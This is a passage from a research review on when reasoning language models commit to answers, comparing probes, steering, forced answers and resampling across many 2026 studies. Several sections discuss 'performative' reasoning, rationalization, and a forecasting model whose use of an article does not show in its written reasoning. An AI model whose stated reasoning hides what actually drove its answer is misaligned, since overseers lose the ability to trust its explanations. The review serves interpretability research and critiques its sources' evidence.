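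A more serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have biased that answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. It is also unclear what the direction represents. When they translated it into vocabulary, it corresponded more to concepts such as "impossible" than to an answer label. Steering towards "impossible" may change how the model assesses the facts, and the false premises would then be part of that assessment rather than support for a conclusion it had already reached.

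### Models trained to reason

The same method largely failed on GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried. The AUC exceeded 0.9 only on Anachronisms, and even on that task steering flipped hardly more answers than the control. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain of thought.

Results differed for decisions about using tools. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests and descriptions of the available software tools. A probe applied before the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. At the strongest setting, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. Steering with a control direction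 from an unrelated true/false task flipped none.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play music. When steered towards using a tool, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set it to 100. Reasoning did not protect the model from steering, which worked more often with thinking on than off (62% against 29% in the largest case). However, steering again continued throughout the reply, so longer replies gave it more tokens to act on. The model's choice may also have been easy to predict for some prompts, since a model with no suitable tool has an obvious reason not to call one.

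*Why2Speak* describes a model that decides whether to intervene, and its reasoning seems to matter. With thinking off, a probe predicted the decision from the prompt with an AUC of 0.997, against 0.621 for a classifier given only the text. With thinking on, the probe stayed close to the text classifier for most of the chain and rose to 0.976 only at the end. So whether the decision is already made at the outset can depend on whether the model is set to reason before acting.

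### The car-wash question

The question of whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away began as a post on the social network Mastodon, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The four chatbots the poster tried all recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Heejin Jo asked Qwen3-8B a 100-meter version of the car wash question 210 times, under five sets of standing instructions and with thinking on or off. The model chose to walk 194 times, to drive (the correct answer) 10 times, and neither 6 times. Excluding ten runs at temperature zero, it chose to walk in 95 of 100 runs with thinking off and in 89 of 100 with thinking on and a budget of 4,096 tokens. Nine of the ten correct answers came with thinking on, so thinking helped occasionally. Two sets of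 instructions stated that the car was in the user's driveway, but this did not clearly help. In one chain of thought, the model briefly considered that the car might already be near the car wash, then recommended walking.

Jo also looked for the answer in the activations, using an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. Its answer was also "walk" in five of the six runs that then recommended driving. Walking may therefore have been the model's default, which long reasoning sometimes overrode late.

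This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Those readings come from just before the recommendation, and in the thinking runs that point comes after the reasoning. At the start of the reply, the oracle read "walk" in only 6 of the 16 runs that ended with that recommendation, and the difference from the rate for unrelated text could easily be due to chance. The unrelated text covered subjects such as philosophy and recipes, so a travel question whose answer was clearly "drive" would have been a better comparison. The oracle's answers also depended on how the question was worded. With the recommendation itself in view, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when asked to choose between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer the model would give.

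Forcing a model to answer without reasoning gives better evidence of an early preference. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) added "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of walking and driving as the answer. Six of seven models gave walking the higher probability in all six phrasings of the question, while GPT-OSS-120B always favoured driving. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, whereas changing the user's goal had smaller and inconsistent effects. The models seem to have responded mainly to how far away the car wash was.

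A single question supports few conclusions, partly because small changes to the instructions can reverse the result. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose driving, the correct answer, in all 100 runs when the prompt imposed an answer format called STAR. With the same format inside two longer prompts, its success rate fell to 0% and 30%. In Jo's experiment, Qwen3-8B chose walking every time when given a role and the STAR format.

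A model may correctly recommend driving to the car wash without considering that the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, gave 14 models 100 scenarios with an unstated requirement and paired each with a version in which the requirement no longer applied. Seven models did markedly worse on the second version because they gave the cautious answer whether or not it was needed. A suitable control for the car wash question would be a trip there to buy a gift card. A model that recommends driving in both cases has probably not noticed why the car matters.

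Thinking changed many answers and made this bias much stronger. In Claude Opus 4.6, it widened the accuracy gap between the two versions from 28 points to 85. But raising the thinking budget from 256 to 16,384 tokens changed the gap by at most 5 points in each of the four models tested.

### Forecasts and the evidence behind them

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Raphaël Sarfati and colleagues studied models trained to predict events from news articles. A probe trained on an 8-billion-parameter model's activations at the end of the prompt predicted whether its forecast would turn out correct, with an AUC of about 0.76. A probe late in the reasoning did no better. Neither probe shows which answer the model favored. Both may be detecting how hard the question is, since the model was far more accurate when the articles contained the answer.

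Forced answers from a 32-billion-parameter version suggest that the forecasts themselves formed early. As the previous section reported, these matched the model's usual answer on 67% of test questions and on 56% of one set of newer questions. Reasoning mostly strengthened whichever answer was already ahead. When the forced answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning only 4% of the time and kept it 72% of the time. The right answer was usually missing from the model's initial candidates, so many of these errors probably reflect missing information more than a failure to reconsider.

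The researchers also removed one article at a time from the 8-billion-parameter model's prompts and compared the new forecasts with the originals. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the probability the model gave for its forecast moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these cases (23%), the wording of the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt, so the model had apparently used the article without its reasoning showing the effect. The true share may be lower, because each probability was an average of only three runs and some of the shifts may have been due to chance.

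Adding evidence had a more visible effect. When the researchers inserted a misleading article, the model accepted and openly cited it on 81.2% of questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on 2.5%. A forecast that changes when an article is removed or added clearly depends on the prompt, but the change doesn't show whether the model formed the forecast before reasoning or while rereading the evidence as it wrote.

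### Predictable answers and decided ones

An answer is predictable if someone can forecast it before the reasoning starts, as with the multiplication of 347 by 268 in the previous section. It is decided if the model's state at that point fixes it, so that the reasoning makes no difference.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point about potentially harmful requests. Some of these requests are so clear that deciding early is not a failing, so the paper checks whether thinking improves decisions. None of the four models it tested became consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Thinking mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, which the paper takes as evidence of rationalization. But this pattern also means that thinking changed some decisions.

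A probe cannot settle the matter, because a model may hold information that it does not use. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained probes to read the carried digits in addition problems from a 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3. He then replaced activations with those from a matched problem that had the opposite carry. In 64 attempts, this never produced the answer that the new carry implied. Li and colleagues found that probes detected the unstated requirement in both Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. Copying in activations from a prompt that stated the requirement multiplied the odds of the right answer about 600-fold in Qwen3-14B but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used steering to shift Qwen3-4B's preference between yes and no, but this did not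 reliably change the answer it wrote. Failed interventions are weaker evidence than successful ones, since the researcher may have changed the wrong activations.

Separating the two possibilities takes interventions on both the early state and the reasoning. A researcher could steer the model only at the end of the prompt, stop before it starts to reason, and then exchange chains between the steered and unsteered versions:

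- If the steered model reads the ordinary chain and still gives the planted answer, the early state affects the answer without going through the text.
- If the unsteered model reads the steered chain and adopts the planted answer, the early state acts through what the model wrote.
- If neither answer changes, although the probe predicted the original one well, there is no sign that the early state decided it.

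Neither of the steering studies above did this. Dalton did exchange chains between three training stages of Olmo 3, but without steering. On addition problems, accuracy depended on which version had written the chain and hardly at all on which version read it, as one would expect if the answer came from the written work.

A simpler test changes one step of the reasoning and lets the model continue. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran this test with Gemma 2 9B on questions it had answered correctly. The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school mathematics and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. The model's overall accuracy was 86.5% on the mathematics and 57.9% on the harder tasks. The changes were numerical in mathematics and verbal in the harder tasks, but the difference persisted when the researchers used comparable changes. Reasoning thus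 appears to constrain answers more when the task is hard for the model.

A correct answer after a false step doesn't prove that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began, because the model still has the question and can solve it again. Making the model answer before it reasons helps to tell whether it had the answer already or worked it out along the way. If it cannot answer correctly without reasoning but recovers after a false step, the right answer must have come from work done during the reasoning.

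## When the answer settles during the reasoning

In studies from 2026, the point at which a model settles on its final answer falls almost anywhere in the chain, even for a single model. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-OSS-20B's forced answer never changes in about half of the chains. On logic puzzles with several solutions, the same model's outcome typically stays open until four fifths of the reasoning is done. Differences in tasks, models and researchers' definitions of settling all contribute to this spread.

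### When the activations run ahead of the text

Boppana and colleagues compared the attention probe, the forced answer and the second-model reader on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. Their questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions usually take several steps. At each point in a chain, they measured how often each method picked the reasoning model's final answer.

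On MMLU-Redux, probes and forced answers did well from the start of the reasoning, while the reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught up only as the chain went on. Averaged over all positions in R1's chains, the best probe was right 88% of the time, compared with 28% for a probe trained on random labels. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started lower and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident in an answer but keeps deliberating in writing without disclosing it. In a summary of the work, they add that they are not accusing the models of deception.

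To quantify this, they fitted a smooth curve to the accuracy data and compared the slopes at every twentieth of the chain:

performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy|

They calculated the same rate with forced answers in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
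| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate compares how fast the methods improve, so a probe that stayed 40 points ahead of the reader throughout would score zero. On MMLU-Redux, the probe starts with high accuracy and has little room to improve. Gemini is told to reply "N/A" when in doubt, which lowers its early accuracy and makes its later improvement steeper. A high rate therefore partly reflects that the answers were predictable at the outset, which does not mean that they were already decided.

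The low rates on GPQA-Diamond could be due to weak probes, which make reasoning look more genuine than it is. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes only on MMLU-Redux, and on GPQA-Diamond the best ones were right just 68% of the time for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. However, forced answers need no training and give almost the same rate for R1, so the contrast between the two sets of questions is solid for that model. It is less clear for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond was still about half its rate on MMLU-Redux.

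The confusion between final answers and next names that Han and colleagues identified probably does not explain the early results on MMLU-Redux. On similar questions, their attention-based probe for Qwen3-8B beat chance by about 40 points more for the final answer than for the next name.

Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models distilled from R1 on MMLU-Redux. Average probe accuracy rose with size, from 55% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73% at 32 billion and 88% for R1. In the smallest model, probes could barely decode the answer at the start of the chain, and it emerged mainly in the second half. The researchers explain that small models find the same questions harder and need more of their reasoning to answer them. That is plausible, but the distilled models are Qwen2.5 models and differ from R1 in more than size. Probes also worked at only a few layers of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter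 models, perhaps because training was unstable.

In one extreme case, R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before R1 began reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change.

The other question asked for the output of `print tuple[0]` in Python 3, which requires parentheses after "print". The probe at first predicted B, the answer under Python 2's rules, and its confidence reached 90% once R1 had gone through each option. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to C. Boppana and colleagues present this as genuine reasoning. It also shows the risk of using a probe to decide when to stop, since stopping at 90% would have given an answer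 that R1 later abandoned.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues looked for a single sentence at which the answer settles. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and GPQA-Diamond. After each sentence i they forced an answer and recorded the step confidence, which is the probability of the likeliest first token:

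pᵢ = maxₐ P(a | question, first i sentences, stub)

Here p₀ is the confidence without any reasoning and pₙ the confidence after the whole chain. The threshold lies halfway between them:

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

At or below τ, the model counts as having no guess. Above it, the model has a final guess if its forced answer matches the one it gives after the full chain, and a mid-guess if the two differ. The commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest rise in confidence:

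i* = arg maxᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence tended to jump rather than build gradually. Gemma often reached the boundary, where confidence crosses the threshold, after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B often reached it after 43% to 68%. Confidence then stayed above the threshold in every chain. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

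The formula finds the sentence at which the model becomes confident in an answer, which may not be its final answer. In an invented chain, the confidence runs 0.2, 0.3, 0.8, 0.75, 0.9, and the forced answer is B at 0.8 and A from then on. The boundary falls on the sentence that made the model confident in B. An appendix to the paper describes pᵢ differently, as the probability of the final answer's first token. That definition would avoid the problem but allow few mid-guesses. Mismatches between the two answers may be rare, since in a later test on AIME problems the forced answer at the boundary matched the final one in every chain the researchers kept.

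Before the boundary, answers often changed. In 41% of the GPT-OSS-20B chains analyzed on MATH-500, the model passed through at least one mid-guess and later dropped it. Two chains on the same problem tended to share their mid-guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scalena and colleagues interpret these changes as genuine revision, and some surely are. But a forced answer can also be an unfinished calculation, and chains that do the same calculation will pass through the same numbers. In one Gemma chain mentioned in the paper, the intermediate guess 21 came from the sum 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. Chains with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens against 306), though longer chains also provide more chances to record one.

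The researchers changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on AIME problems by up to 5, up or down, and then forced the model to answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed the same share after it. At 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%.

When the researchers corrupted the early text, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no later sentences from which to recover the answer. When they corrupted the late text, they left the early part intact, and that part was enough by itself to produce the answer. A fairer test would corrupt the early part and leave the rest in place.

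The model evidently draws on the late text when it answers, since corrupting half the numbers in that text changed 28% of answers even though the model could still read all the sound working before it. This doesn't show that the original text contributed anything, because a passage that only repeats the right answer can still mislead the model once someone falsifies it.

The choice of chains also matters. Scalena and colleagues dropped problems that a model solved without reasoning, as well as chains that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This excluded answers that were present from the start and favored chains with a large rise in confidence. They acknowledge that this biases the sample towards problems on which reasoning helps. They also warn against treating the late text as useless, since it might adjust the model's confidence or help it with follow-up questions.

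### The last change of answer

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* takes a more direct approach and records when the forced answer changes for the last time. For an answer trajectory A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, the last change comes right after step

t* = max{i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁}

with t* = −1 if the answer never changes. According to the abstract, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

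The 32% is an average over four kinds of task. The forced answer changed on 77% to 81% of mathematics problems with numeric answers, 37% to 47% of tasks that required writing a search query, 33% to 41% of multiple-choice questions and only 1% to 2% of tasks that required choosing a tool. The lower figure in each pair excludes changes that did not last for several sentences. "Decide early" therefore fairly describes how Qwen3-4B chose tools, but not how it did mathematics. Some of the changes in mathematics may again be intermediate results that the model gave when interrupted.

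The paper also covers three harder sets of questions:

| Questions | Accuracy | Answer changed | Reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 5% | 51–61% | 50–67% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56% | 56–65% | 46–60% |
| AIME 2026 | 73% | 73% | 16–33% |

Difficulty alone does not explain how often the model changes its answer. It made the fewest changes on Humanity's Last Exam and the most on AIME, where its accuracy was highest. The model may have had no way to improve on its first guess at an obscure expert question, whereas it could work through a competition problem by calculation.

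Under a stricter definition, commitment can come even later. Dalton counts an answer as committed only from the point after which every forced answer is correct. In Olmo 3's arithmetic chains, this point usually came near the end. The model could often answer correctly at the prompt, but its accuracy fell once it was writing out the calculation. Dalton therefore prefers to say that a test can access information about the answer, not that the model has settled on it.

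### Puzzles with several right answers

Continuations may agree only because the model solves the problem correctly each time. Puzzles with more than one solution help here, because a model could solve them correctly and still reach different answers. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave models puzzles that match five items one-to-one with five values, where several arrangements satisfy the clues. They took about 24 chains each from Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo 3.1 32B, half on puzzles with four solutions and half on puzzles with six. They cut each chain at every tenth of its length, ran 16 continuations from each cut and measured how many ended in the original chain's solution.

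The median chain first reached 90% agreement at these points:

| Model | Four solutions | Six solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% of the reasoning | 70% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 80% |

The answer may settle later than these estimates suggest. To reach 90%, 15 of the 16 continuations from a cut must agree, and a cut with a true agreement rate of only 80% still has about a 14% chance of getting that many. With nine cuts per chain, some will reach 90% early by luck. The samples are also small, and Hou and Tang describe the analysis as exploratory.

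Agreement rose most noticeably when a model first tried out an assignment, as in "Suppose E4 = V2". It rose by 44 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 18 for OLMo and 11 for GPT-OSS-20B between the cut before that sentence and the cut after it. Such a trial resembles the sharp boundary that Scalena and colleagues describe, but for GPT-OSS-20B it accounts for only a small part of the change in agreement. Hou and Tang conclude that commitment builds up over much of the reasoning.

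The eventual solution was fairly predictable from the puzzle itself, even though many chains remained open until well past the middle. Hou and Tang wrote down in advance which solution a simple search would reach first if it began with the item that had the fewest possible values. For each of six models, this solution was the most frequent valid answer on 63% to 69% of 192 new presentations of such puzzles, compared with about 21% for a random guess.

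The models could still reach the other solutions. On puzzles with six solutions, the three models gave the least favored one in only 4% to 10% of free attempts, but reached it at least 95% of the time when extra clues ruled out the other five. Extra clues also make a puzzle easier, so this result shows what the models can reach with help, but not what they were considering when they answered freely.

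### Does the task or the model decide the timing?

Boppana and colleagues concluded that performative reasoning depends on how hard the task is. Scalena and colleagues dispute this and find that the model family has the stronger effect. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams chose their problems and what they measured.

Boppana and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between recall questions and questions that need several steps. Scalena and colleagues had no set of recall questions, and they discarded any question a model could answer without reasoning, which removed the easy problems where an effect of difficulty would be most visible. The studies share only one question set, GPQA-Diamond.

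Boppana and colleagues' own figures suggest that performativity may also depend on the model. On GPQA-Diamond, the performativity rates of R1 and GPT-OSS differ by 0.215, slightly more than the 0.208 difference between GPT-OSS's rates on the two sets of questions. Two models and two question sets are too few to show whether the model or the question set matters more in general.

The definitions can place commitment at different steps of the same chain. In an invented ten-step chain whose right answer is A, the forced answer is A after step 2, B after steps 3 to 6, and A from step 7 on. The largest rise in confidence comes at step 4, when the model becomes sure of B. Parekh and Goyal, who use the first correct forced answer, would place commitment at step 2. The boundary formula gives step 4, and the last change of answer gives step 7.

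*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* provides the best available comparison. It uses forced answers on several tasks to test four Qwen3 models, as well as GPT-OSS-20B at two settings of reasoning effort. The figures below count every change of answer, however brief. MC stands for multiple choice.

| Model | Answer changed, MC | Answer changed, numeric | Reasoning after last change, MC | Reasoning after last change, numeric |
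|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41% | 81% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 79% | 36% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45% | 82% | 35% | 51% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32% | 69% | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 50% | 92% | 36% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 44% | 90% | 47% | 40% |

Whether the answer changes at all depends mainly on the task. In every row, the share of chains in which the answer changed was 30 to 46 points higher for numeric problems than for multiple-choice questions, while the models differed by at most 23 points on either task. The timing of the last change varied more between models than between tasks. Models differed by up to 25 points on the same task, but no model differed by more than about 15 points between the tasks. The timing figures appear to cover only chains in which the answer changed. Scalena and colleagues similarly dropped problems solved without reasoning,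 which probably explains much of the strong model effect they found.

"Model family" may be the wrong name for this effect. With the same parameters, GPT-OSS-20B wrote 25% of its numeric reasoning after its answer last changed at medium effort, and 40% at high effort. A boundary measured as a share of the chain moves earlier when a model writes more checks at the end, even if the model takes the same number of tokens to reach its answer. Part of the gap between Gemma and GPT-OSS-20B could therefore reflect how much each model writes after reaching its final answer.

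Jia and Mu found a link between task difficulty and the damage done by false steps, but it concerns the influence of the text, not when the answer settles. The link also held in Llama 3.1 8B but was weaker in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so training seems to matter too. In their analysis of Gemma, they attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to task difficulty. That is relative to the type of false step, so it doesn't show whether difficulty matters more than the model.

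### Whether "wait" marks a change of answer

Reasoning models often write "wait", "but" or "let me check", which readers naturally take as signs that the answer is in doubt. The data from Boppana and colleagues support a weaker claim than the one in their abstract, that backtracking and "aha" moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading.

They had Gemini mark the steps at which a model backtracked, had a sudden insight or reconsidered. They then separated out the chains where the probe stayed at 90% or higher from start to finish, which were 215 of R1's 522 chains on MMLU-Redux. Marked steps made up 2.0% of all steps in these confident chains and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. Such steps were therefore about half as common in the confident chains, which is a real difference but far from their appearing "almost exclusively"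 in the others. The overall rates of 3.8% and 8.9% imply that the confident chains contained roughly 15% of R1's marked steps and 10% of GPT-OSS's.

A chain belongs to the comparison group if the probe starts at 85% and stays there, so this group does not consist of chains with large shifts either. Boppana and colleagues also looked for shifts directly, defining one as a change of 20 percentage points between neighboring steps. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps after a shift as in stretches without one, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, marked steps seemed to come before the shifts in some comparisons. The patterns also varied with window size and threshold, and the researchers conclude that there is no consistent local relationship between reconsideration and shifts.

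Counting words gives a similarly weak signal. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opened with words such as "wait", "but" or "check" about as often before the commitment boundary as after it. About 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences began with "but" on each side. This is compatible with Boppana and colleagues' result, because frequent backtracking can suggest that a whole chain is uncertain without showing where the answer changed.

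The word "wait" can also serve different purposes. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses before the jump in the answer's probability, where the model typically reconsiders or extends its reasoning, from later uses that introduce a check or a summary. A reader cannot apply this distinction directly, because it requires knowing when the jump occurs.

Once a model has written down a candidate answer, further reflection rarely changes it. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that more than 90% of reflections in eight reasoning models confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong, and that in most settings fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These figures exclude changes made before the first written candidate, when many intermediate guesses may occur. The confirming reflections also include genuine checks that found no error.

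Models in that study reflected more on easier problems. *AhaPro* (2026) reports the opposite trend for shifts in which a model tries to adjust its reasoning. These averaged 0.03 per problem on MATH-500, 0.32 on the harder AIME 2024 and 0.53 on rebus puzzles. The two papers used different models and definitions, but together they suggest that routine checking is most common on easy problems, while attempts to change course are most common on hard ones.

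### The cost of stopping early

If the rest of a chain no longer affects the answer, a system could stop there and save the computation. The accuracy lost by stopping early is a practical measure of how often the later text mattered. Boppana and colleagues stopped the chain when a probe's confidence reached a set threshold (95% for R1) and returned the probe's answer. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on MATH-500 chains to recognize a final guess, stopped the chain after the probe detected one or more in a row, and then made the model answer.

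| Model and questions | Reasoning saved | Accuracy lost, relative to full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 68% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33% | none |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 61% | 5.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26% | 1.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500, one reading | 39% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500, five readings in a row | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, ZebraLogic | 6% | 11% |

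Stopping early on recall questions saves a lot with little loss of accuracy. Even a well-calibrated probe should cause a small loss, because a reading of 95% should be wrong about one time in twenty. On ZebraLogic, accuracy falls from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%. Logic puzzles produce many confident intermediate guesses, and the probe may have mistaken some of them for final answers. If so, the loss came from stopping the chain before the boundary, and it does not by itself show that text after the boundary corrects mistakes.

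Stopping early is riskier in mathematics. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports in its main text an accuracy loss of roughly 4% on numeric problems when a general-purpose probe saves 1,000 tokens per problem. The detailed results in its appendix show larger losses of 7.7 points at 861 tokens saved and 19.2 points at 1,048. These figures are rough because the test set apparently had only about 78 numeric problems, but accuracy clearly drops fast once the probe stops the reasoning too soon.

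An answer that has stopped changing may be wrong. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined mistakes by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and scored every answer option at each quarter of the reasoning. In 33.8% of the mistakes, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint and stayed ahead at every later check, so stopping there would have produced the same mistake. In the other two thirds, the wrong option took a lasting lead only in the second half.

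## Whether other answers stay within reach

A model that has settled on one answer may still be able to give others, as Hou and Tang's models did when extra clues ruled out the solutions they preferred. Such answers are accessible in some sense, but researchers use the word in at least three:

- An answer is reachable from a prefix if a measurable share of that prefix's continuations end in it.
- It is represented in the activations if a probe can read its probability there, or if steering can bring it out.
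- It is available on a restart if the model gives it in some fresh attempts at the question.

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a model might answer a question ten times from scratch, giving A four times and B six times. One of the chains that ends in B contains an early mistake, and all 100 continuations from its tenth sentence also end in B. The model can reach A by restarting, but not from that sentence. A probe might still find traces of A in the activations there, but this would be of little use if no continuation ever returned to A.

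### One token that changes the outcome

Forking Paths Analysis looks for forks, the tokens at which a different choice of wording would sharply change the outcome distribution. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, set it out in four steps:

1. The model answers a question once. At every position, the researchers record the likeliest tokens and their probabilities.
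2. At each position, they try every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and sample 30 continuations from each.
3. A second model reads the final answer off each continuation.
4. The researchers average the results, giving each token its probability as a weight.

If y₍<t₎ is the text before position t, and o₍t,w₎ is the distribution of answers among the continuations that begin with token w, the outcome distribution at t is

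o₍t₎ = Σ₍w₎ p(w | x, y₍<t₎) × o₍t,w₎

Suppose the model's next word is "so" with probability 0.7 or "but" with probability 0.3. After "so", 90% of continuations end in answer A, and after "but", 20% do. Before the model samples the word, the overall share of continuations that end in A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Afterward, the share is either 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the word.

The paper also weights each continuation by its probability. Sampling already makes likely continuations more common, so this weighting counts their likelihood twice and may make the distribution look more one-sided than it is.

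To find sudden changes automatically, Bigelow and colleagues reduce each distribution to its distance from the one at the start:

d₍t₎ = ‖o₍t₎ − o₍0₎‖

They fit this curve with straight segments and call a break between two segments a change point. They count a chain as having a change point if at least one break is more than nine times as probable as none. Measuring only the distance from the start can hide some changes. For example, if three answers start out equally likely, certainty in the first is as far from the start as certainty in the second, so a switch between them would not show.

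They tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with about 30 questions for most of them. The share of questions with a change point ranged from zero, when the model tracked coin flips, to 63%, when it joined the last letters of four names. On two sets of mathematics word problems, it was 27% and 30%. In one question, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" and the distribution collapsed to Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Some forks looked trivial. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by", and both answers were wrong.

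The researchers also estimated how often a chain would reach its end without drawing a token that greatly changed the outcome. If h₍t₎ is the total probability of such tokens at position t, the chance of this is

S = (1 − h₍1₎)(1 − h₍2₎) … (1 − h₍T₎)

If each of 150 tokens carries a 1% risk of changing a chain's course, the chance of staying on course throughout is only 22%. (The paper's formula multiplies the risks themselves, which would keep this survival probability, S, close to 1, so it is probably a misprint.) Average survival was between 13% and 33% on every task. It was 20% on coin flips, although none of those chains had a change point. The chains that GPT-3.5 wrote for this task did not change course, but many less likely words would have made them do so.

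These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 was not trained to reason at length, so its abrupt loss of alternatives after one false name doesn't show that current reasoning models lose theirs as abruptly. Hou and Tang's more recent figures suggest a slower loss, at least on puzzles with several solutions. The method itself gives direct evidence of which answers are reachable from a prefix, but it used about a million tokens per chain.

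### Other answers in the activations

If researchers could read the outcome distribution from the activations, they could avoid most of that sampling. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* using Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model that they prompted to think step by step.

In their main example, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the model must find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The model correctly worked out that the book had cost 25.00, so the right answer was a 3% profit. But before doing the subtraction, it wrote that it could "calculate the loss", and it finished with a 3% loss. The word "loss", at token 114, sharply shifted the outcome distribution from the right answer to the wrong one.

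The researchers then tried to steer the model back. They collected 500 chains that ended in the right answer and 500 that did not, and subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other. They kept the vector from the position and layer that best separated the two groups, which were token 200 and layer 12. Starting at each token of the original chain in turn, they added this vector to the activations from there on and sampled ten continuations:

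steering success = share of steered continuations with the right answer − share without steering

Steering success was relatively high until token 114, then fell abruptly to nearly zero. Across token positions, it correlated at 0.57 with the right answer's probability without steering, with both on a logarithmic scale.

Subtracting the unsteered share does not explain this pattern. After "loss", the right answer had very little probability, so steering had the most room to raise it but still failed. Steering that starts later also has fewer tokens to act on, but this would cause a gradual decline rather than a drop at one word. The correlation is weaker evidence than the drop, because neighboring tokens are not independent observations and a single drop in both curves can produce a correlation this large.

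Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer when it is least certain. But they measured the probability of one particular answer, which is different from uncertainty, because a probability near 1 would mean the model was almost certain. The steering vector may also have been poorly suited to this test. It came from near the end of the chains, where the answer had probably already appeared in the text, so it may have captured the naming of an answer more than the reasoning behind it. A different vector might still have worked after token 114.

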